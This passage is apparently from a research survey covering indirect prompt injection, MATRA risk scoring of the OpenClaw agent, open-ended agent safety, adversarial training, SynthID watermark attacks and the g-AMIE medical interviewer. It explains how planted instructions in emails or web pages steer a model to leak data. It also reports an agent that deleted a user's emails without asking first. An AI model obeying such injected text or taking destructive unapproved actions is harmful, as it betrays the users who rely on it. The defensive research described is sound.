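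This correlation agrees with the theory but is weaker evidence than the proof, because better training might improve both scores without either causing the other. The framework also leaves out relations between objects, so a list of concepts containing "cat" and "person" is the same whether the cat is sitting on the person or the reverse. Developers could still use the measure to identify models that are likely to fail on rare combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) examined combinations of two concepts, and the 2026 work extends the analysis to many.

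### Instructions hidden in the data

At CISPA, Fritz continued the Saarbrücken work on privacy and attacks. Fritz's listed publications include a 2020 paper on detecting bystanders in photographs so that software can protect their privacy. They also include model-stealing papers from 2024 and 2025, the latter on medical models. Several others are about membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This matters most for medical records, and one of Fritz's projects develops synthetic health data with strong privacy guarantees.

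The best known of the CISPA papers is probably *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023), by Kai Greshake, Sahar Abdelnabi, Fritz and others, on *indirect prompt injection*. A language model receives its user's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker can exploit this without interacting with the model, by planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will read later. Greshake and colleagues demonstrated the problem on Microsoft's Bing Chat and on their own test applications. They described how an attacker might use it to obtain a user's data, mislead the user or spread the attack to other systems. Their demonstrations showed that a product already in use had this weakness, but did not establish how often attackers would succeed.

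The problem is still unsolved. *MATRA* (2026), by Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues including Fritz, concludes that existing defences can make a successful injection less likely, or perhaps detect it, but can't rule it out. *Get My Drift?* (2025), which Fritz wrote with Abdelnabi and others, tries to detect injections by looking for changes in a model's internal activity that suggest outside material has drawn it away from the user's task. Stutz now works on defences at Google DeepMind.

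If some injections will always succeed, the damage depends on what the model can do afterwards. MATRA is a method for estimating that damage in a particular system. An analyst lists what needs protecting, rates how bad it would be to lose it, and draws a tree of the ways an attacker could cause that loss. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so it is given the likelihood of its least likely step. If a step can be carried out in several ways, it is given the likelihood of the easiest one. The analyst then multiplies likelihood by impact, each rated on a three-level scale, to get a risk score of up to 9.

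Van hamme and colleagues applied the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, read files and send messages. They imagined a developer who uses it to answer customers' emails, and a malicious customer who wants other customers' records. The customer has to take control of the assistant and then get the data out. With the default settings, the risk was 9. Running commands in a container without network access left it at 9, because the assistant could still send data out through its messaging tools, which run outside the container. The risk fell to 3 only when the developer also restricted who could receive email and filtered outgoing messages. The rating for taking control of the assistant stayed high because the assistant still had to read customers' emails.

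The assistant can also cause harm without an attacker. In another scenario, it corrupts customers' bookings by making a mistake in a database command during a routine request. Giving it read-only access lowered that risk from 6 to 3.

These scores are expert judgements, and the team did not carry out the attacks. MATRA is therefore better for comparing safeguards than for predicting how often something will go wrong. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) uses actual reports instead, sorting 470 security advisories by the part of the system they affect and the technique involved. They are better evidence of weaknesses in OpenClaw, though an advisory normally records a flaw whether or not anyone has exploited it.

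### Should safety come before open-ended agents?

A test of a system may mean little if the system keeps changing afterwards. This worry is central to *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, which Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), including Abdelnabi and Fritz, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. They call a system open-ended if it keeps producing things that an observer finds new but can learn from. One example would be an agent that never stops inventing its own scientific problems.

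Their main argument is that a system that passes a safety check today may still produce unsafe outputs later. By definition, the system will eventually produce something harder to predict, however much an observer knows at a given time, and a safety check covers only what the observer can foresee. They recommend continuous monitoring, limits on how far each new output may depart from earlier ones, and safety rules that adapt with the system.

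The argument has a gap, because unpredictable outputs are not necessarily dangerous. A program that endlessly composes new melodies might satisfy the definition and harm nobody. Danger also depends on what the system can do, which a sandbox or restricted permissions can limit even when nobody can predict its outputs. Sheth and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that a loss of alignment with human values doesn't follow from the definition alone, and they would accept looser controls in art or games. One of their examples from practice, an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a user's emails after it lost an instruction to ask first, was a serious failure of memory rather than of open-ended invention.

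The most difficult objection they discuss is that nobody may be able to make such systems safe in advance. If the systems are as unpredictable as they claim, safeguards may either fail or restrict the systems too much to be useful, and "safety first" would then amount to a ban. They reply that they only want the risks analysed early, not broad restrictions on development. That is easier to defend but weaker than the demand in their title, since a developer could analyse the risks, find no solution and deploy the system anyway.

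### ELSA and Abdelnabi's group

Fritz coordinates the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI (ELSA), a network of universities, research institutes and companies that work on robustness, privacy and human oversight. CISPA describes the network as EU-funded.

Abdelnabi did her doctorate with Fritz at CISPA and now leads a research group in Tübingen. The position paper lists her affiliations as the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen and the Tübingen AI Center. Her work with Fritz also includes a 2024 study of language models that negotiate with one another, some of them maliciously. She trained with Fritz after he had left Schiele's department, so any influence the department had on her probably came through him.

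## Systems in use: David Stutz at Google DeepMind

A watermark in daily use has to work on billions of images that its designers never see, including some that people have altered to defeat it. Stutz had studied a version of that problem in Saarbrücken, where he researched how a classifier can withstand kinds of attack not used in its training.

### Confidence that falls as an image changes

Standard adversarial training teaches a classifier to be highly confident in the right label even on altered images. Stutz, Hein and Schiele argued in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2020) that the resulting robustness doesn't extend to changes not covered in training. An attacker can often succeed by making changes slightly larger than the training limit, ε, or by changing a few pixels a lot when training covered only small changes to every pixel.

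Their method teaches the model to become less confident as the change grows. For each altered training image, the model has to output a mixture of the correct label and an even spread over all K classes:

target = λ · (correct label) + (1 − λ) · (1/K for every class), where λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)^10

Here ‖δ‖ is the largest change to any pixel, which in training never exceeds ε. With ten classes, the target for the correct class is 100 per cent on an unaltered image. It drops to 41 per cent when the largest change is a tenth of ε, and to barely above 10 per cent, close to a random guess, at half of ε. Half of the images in each training batch are unaltered so that the model still learns the right labels. In use, the model rejects any image on which its confidence falls below a threshold. Stutz and colleagues expected the low confidence to extend to changes of other kinds and sizes, because an even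 spread across the classes, unlike a confident label, is a sensible output for almost any input.

They set the threshold on held-out images so that the model would reject at most 1 per cent of the ordinary images it classified correctly. Then they attacked it in seven ways, with up to 50 restarts, and counted only the most successful attempt on each image. Most of the attacks tried to raise the model's confidence in a wrong label, because the model would reject a low-confidence mistake. The table shows the share of wrong answers among attacked images that could get past the threshold. The standard model could also reject images. Both models had trained only on the first kind of attack. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

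| Attack | SVHN, standard (%) | SVHN, new method (%) | CIFAR-10, standard (%) | CIFAR-10, new method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to every pixel (used in training) | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| The same, twice as large | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| Limit on the overall size of the change (L2) | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
| A few pixels changed freely | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

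The new method did much better against most of the unfamiliar attacks, but on CIFAR-10 it gave almost no protection once the familiar attack doubled in size. It also lost less accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, before any rejection, its error was 10.1 per cent, compared with 16.6 for standard adversarial training and 8.3 for a model with no defence. TRADES, a rival method that used a network about ten times as large, did better against the familiar attack on CIFAR-10, with an error of 43.5 per cent, but worse against the last two kinds in the table.

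These figures don't count rejected images as errors, so they are little guide to how well the model withstands an attacker who only wants to stop it from answering. Such an attack would matter more for a self-driving car than for a photo archive. The figures also depend heavily on how thorough the testing was, and a less thorough test would have made the new method look much safer than it was. On SVHN, the best single attack on the new method produced an error of 23.6 per cent, while all the attacks combined produced 39.1 per cent. For the standard model, one attack alone produced 52.1 per cent, close to the combined 56.0 per cent.

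### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID-Image consists of two neural networks. The encoder takes a finished image x and returns a nearly identical one, f(x), that carries the watermark. The decoder, g, scores how likely an image is to carry the mark. The two networks are trained together so that g can distinguish f(x) from x, even after a random everyday change such as cropping or compression. The visible difference between x and f(x) must stay below a limit.

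The mathematics resembles that of adversarial examples, except that here the network on the receiving end has trained to notice the change.

The encoder works on finished images, so it can watermark them regardless of which model made them. Gowal and colleagues chose this design even though some methods that build the watermark into the generation process need not lower image quality at all. With those methods, each new image generator could have a different kind of watermark, and Google would have to run many detectors. The team expects detection to be the larger workload, because websites and search engines would check images far more often than anyone generates them.

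The watermark can also carry a hidden message, or payload, that identifies the service that made the image. Image quality, robustness and payload size trade off against one another. A more visible mark survives more damage and holds more information, but developers of image generators won't accept visible flaws. Some images, such as logos, pixel art and black-and-white drawings, leave very little room to hide a watermark, and the system can skip the most difficult ones, such as nearly uniform images.

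Team members checked that the mark was invisible by trying to tell which image in a pair carried it. The team's target was a success rate within ten percentage points of the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Outside raters looked for flaws in one image at a time, which is closer to what a user would experience.

### Cropping, compression and filters

Gowal and colleagues published test results for SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partners. It hides 136 bits in a 512 × 512-pixel image. They marked 10,000 photographs and applied 30 common changes, including rotation, cropping, noise, overlaid text and combinations of these. They set each detector to raise a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of unmarked images, averaged over the harshest versions of the changes.

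With changes of random strength, SynthID-O detected 99.98 per cent of the marked images, and the next best system, Meta's WAM, detected 90.62 per cent. At the harshest settings, SynthID-O detected 99.72 per cent and WAM 83.37 per cent. The gap was widest for harsh combinations of changes, where SynthID-O detected 98.06 per cent and WAM 55.96 per cent. Raters also found that SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws, so its robustness did not come from using a stronger mark.

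The comparison probably favours SynthID-O somewhat. The team chose and tuned the list of changes while developing its own system, and argues that developers of competing systems had overlooked common ones such as flips and small rotations. A detector that never trained on flipped images will do badly on them. Image size does not explain the lead, because when the team repeated the test at the resolution best suited to each system, SynthID-O scored the same and the next best system reached about 87 per cent with random changes and 79 per cent at the harshest settings.

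These figures are for the partner variant. Gowal and colleagues give no equivalent results for the version that marks Google's own images. That version had marked over ten billion images and video frames by October 2025. This scale shows that the system is fast enough, and its marks discreet enough, for Google to use it routinely, but not how often the detector is wrong.

### Deliberate attacks

Unlike someone cropping a photograph for a website, an attacker is trying to defeat the watermark and can keep trying until something works. The attacker may want to remove the watermark from a fake so that it passes as a real photograph, or forge one on a real, embarrassing photograph so that it passes as a fake.

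Training g to resist everyday changes means making it right on average over random changes, while training it to resist attackers means making it right even for the most damaging change anyone can find. Gowal and colleagues write that the adversarial training needed to resist attackers "remains largely unsolved". They settle for enforcing robustness only against attackers with limited information and computing power, and try to make attacks too expensive to carry out on a large scale. Their published benchmark does not measure how often such attacks succeed.

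Other defences don't depend on training. Google can limit how many images a person may check. The mark depends on the content of the image, so copying it onto another picture shouldn't work. Google could also make forgery harder by storing a compact description of each image it generates and requiring a suspicious image to match one of these as well as carry the mark. The encoder needs particular care, because Google can quickly replace a weak detector but can't recall images that already carry a weak mark.

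Gowal and colleagues cite two of the department's research projects as examples of what an attacker might do to a watermarking system. These are the model-stealing attack by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, and Oh's work on reverse-engineering black-box models. They also suggest making watermarks hard for a copied model to learn, and cite *Prediction Poisoning*, the department's defence against model stealing. This connection is closer, but they mention the defence as something a watermark designer may need and do not say that SynthID uses it.

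SynthID's designers cite *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* twice. One citation supports the point that robustness against many kinds of attack at once is hard to achieve. The other appears in a list of studies showing that attempts to detect and filter out adversarial examples have failed. Stutz and colleagues showed in 2020 that two earlier detectors did badly against strong attacks, with errors of 73 and 91 per cent on SVHN, but they also offered their own method as a better way to reject such images. As far as the SynthID paper shows, its designers did not use that method.

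### From a score to a decision

The decoder produces a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be for the system to report a watermark. Earlier methods often relied on statistical assumptions, such as that each bit read from an unmarked image behaves like the toss of a fair coin. Other researchers had already found that the bits usually don't behave this way. Gowal and colleagues favour conformal p-values, which need no such assumption.

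The calculation uses n unmarked images that played no part in training. For a new image,

p = (1 + number of unmarked images that score at least as high) / (n + 1)

Suppose that 4 of 999 unmarked images score at least as high as the new one. Then p = (1 + 4)/1000 = 0.005. A system that reports a watermark only when p is at most 1 per cent would report one here, but a system with a 0.1 per cent threshold would not. The threshold also limits false alarms, so the first system will report a watermark for at most 1 per cent of unmarked images. Stricter guarantees need more unmarked images, because with 999 of them p can't fall below 0.001. A limit of one false alarm in a million would take at least 999,999.

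A second calculation does the same with marked images, counting how many score as low as the new one. If 300 of 999 do, the second p-value is 0.301, so the score is ordinary for a marked image and the two results agree. A badly damaged image might have a score that is plausible for both groups. The system can then abstain, which lets it limit both false alarms and missed watermarks but leaves some images undecided.

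The guarantee holds only if new images resemble the ones used for calibration. The team can update the calibration set when the images change, and can include altered copies of each image to account for cropping and similar edits. Including copies doubles the guaranteed limit on false alarms, from 1 to 2 per cent in this example, though Gowal and colleagues never saw the actual rate rise. Attacks are harder to account for, because images that attackers design to mislead the detector are not typical of new images.

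For the use of altered copies, the paper relies on *Conformal Prediction under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, a 2023 article by Stutz and five others. This is the most specific link between SynthID and Stutz's research, but Schiele was not a co-author, and the p-values come from statisticians elsewhere. SynthID also somewhat resembles Stutz's doctoral work, which used held-out images to set an error rate and let the model decline to answer. Setting a threshold this way is common, so the resemblance is only weak evidence that SynthID derives from that work.

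Stutz's individual contribution to SynthID can't be determined from the paper, which lists nine core contributors in random order, followed by many others, and doesn't specify who designed which part.

### A detector open to everyone

When the paper appeared, only selected testers could use Google's verification service. In November 2025, Google let anyone check an image in its Gemini app (Kohli and Richardson, 2025, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*). In October 2026, it opened a separate website for checking images, video and audio. By then, Google had marked more than 180 billion images and videos and was handling over a million verification requests a day across Search, Gemini and Chrome, according to Constantin (2026, *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*). This total isn't directly comparable with the earlier ten billion, which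 counted video frames.

OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao have also adopted the watermark, and the website recognises their media as well as Google's. Google says that Apple will follow. Wider adoption matters because Gowal and colleagues had warned that SynthID alone would not solve the problem of tracing AI-generated media, and that all the major companies would have to mark their output. The invisible watermark has also become more important because Google began to let users remove the visible one from AI content in August 2026, as Bonk (2026) reported in *Google will now allow users to remove visible watermarks from AI content*.

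The website gives one of two answers, "detected" or "not detected". Rijo (2026) explains in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that "not detected" means only that the detector found no confident signal. The file may be a real photograph, come from a company that doesn't use SynthID, or have lost its mark through heavy editing. Users therefore can't distinguish "no watermark" from "can't tell", which removes much of the benefit of abstention. Nor can they tell from a "detected" answer whether an image was generated by AI or is a real one edited with AI.

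Google admits in its documents for the website that the detector can, very rarely, flag a file without a watermark, but Rijo found no accuracy rates in them. At a million requests a day, if half concerned unmarked files and the detector wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of those, as in the published benchmark, it would raise about 500 false alarms a day, though the true rate may be far lower.

Opening the detector also helps attackers, who can now alter an image and check whether the mark is gone. Google sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software, which fits the paper's aim of making attacks require more resources. But a patient attacker with a single important image might not need many attempts.

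### A medical interviewer that may not give advice

Stutz has also worked on AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tests g-AMIE, a version that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment advice. A second model checks each message before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contain such advice, up to three times. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case summary with a proposed diagnosis and a draft message to the patient. A physician later reviews and edits these and decides whether to send the message. The paper lists Stutz, among 35 authors, as one of two equal technical contributors and one of two leaders, which is more detail about his role than the SynthID paper gives.

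The study used 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a physician in the first years of independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to withhold advice and write a summary. Experienced physicians then reviewed the summaries without knowing who had written them, and another group of physicians rated the results.

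| Result | g-AMIE (%) | Physicians (%) | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with no individual medical advice | 90.0 | 71.7 | 91.7 |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI model | 81.7 | 53.3 | 63.3 |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3 | 35.0 | 43.3 |

Even with the second model, the system gave advice in six of the 60 interviews. It asked about only 64.2 per cent of the warning signs that examiners considered important, though this was more than either human group did.

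These results don't show that g-AMIE is better than clinicians at their normal work. Few physicians interview patients by text without offering any opinion, and Vedadi and colleagues say the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do. Physicians spent about 40 per cent less time reviewing a g-AMIE case than conducting a full text consultation, but the consultation times came from an earlier study.

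The results for the reviewing physicians are less encouraging, which matters because the design depends on human review. The reviewers approved g-AMIE's message, sometimes after editing it, in 93.3 per cent of cases. Their edits did not improve the diagnosis in 93.3 per cent of cases and made it worse in 21.7 per cent. The independent physicians rated the reviewers' decisions favourably only half the time, mostly because they thought the notes needed different editing. Review is still valuable because the physician who signs off on the advice takes legal and professional responsibility for it, but in this study it did little to correct the system's mistakes.

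The 2020 classifier declines to answer when its confidence is low, but g-AMIE has to withhold advice from every patient, however high its confidence, because a licensed professional must be accountable for medical decisions. The study was a simulation with actors, so it is evidence about a proposed way of working, not about a system already in public use like SynthID.
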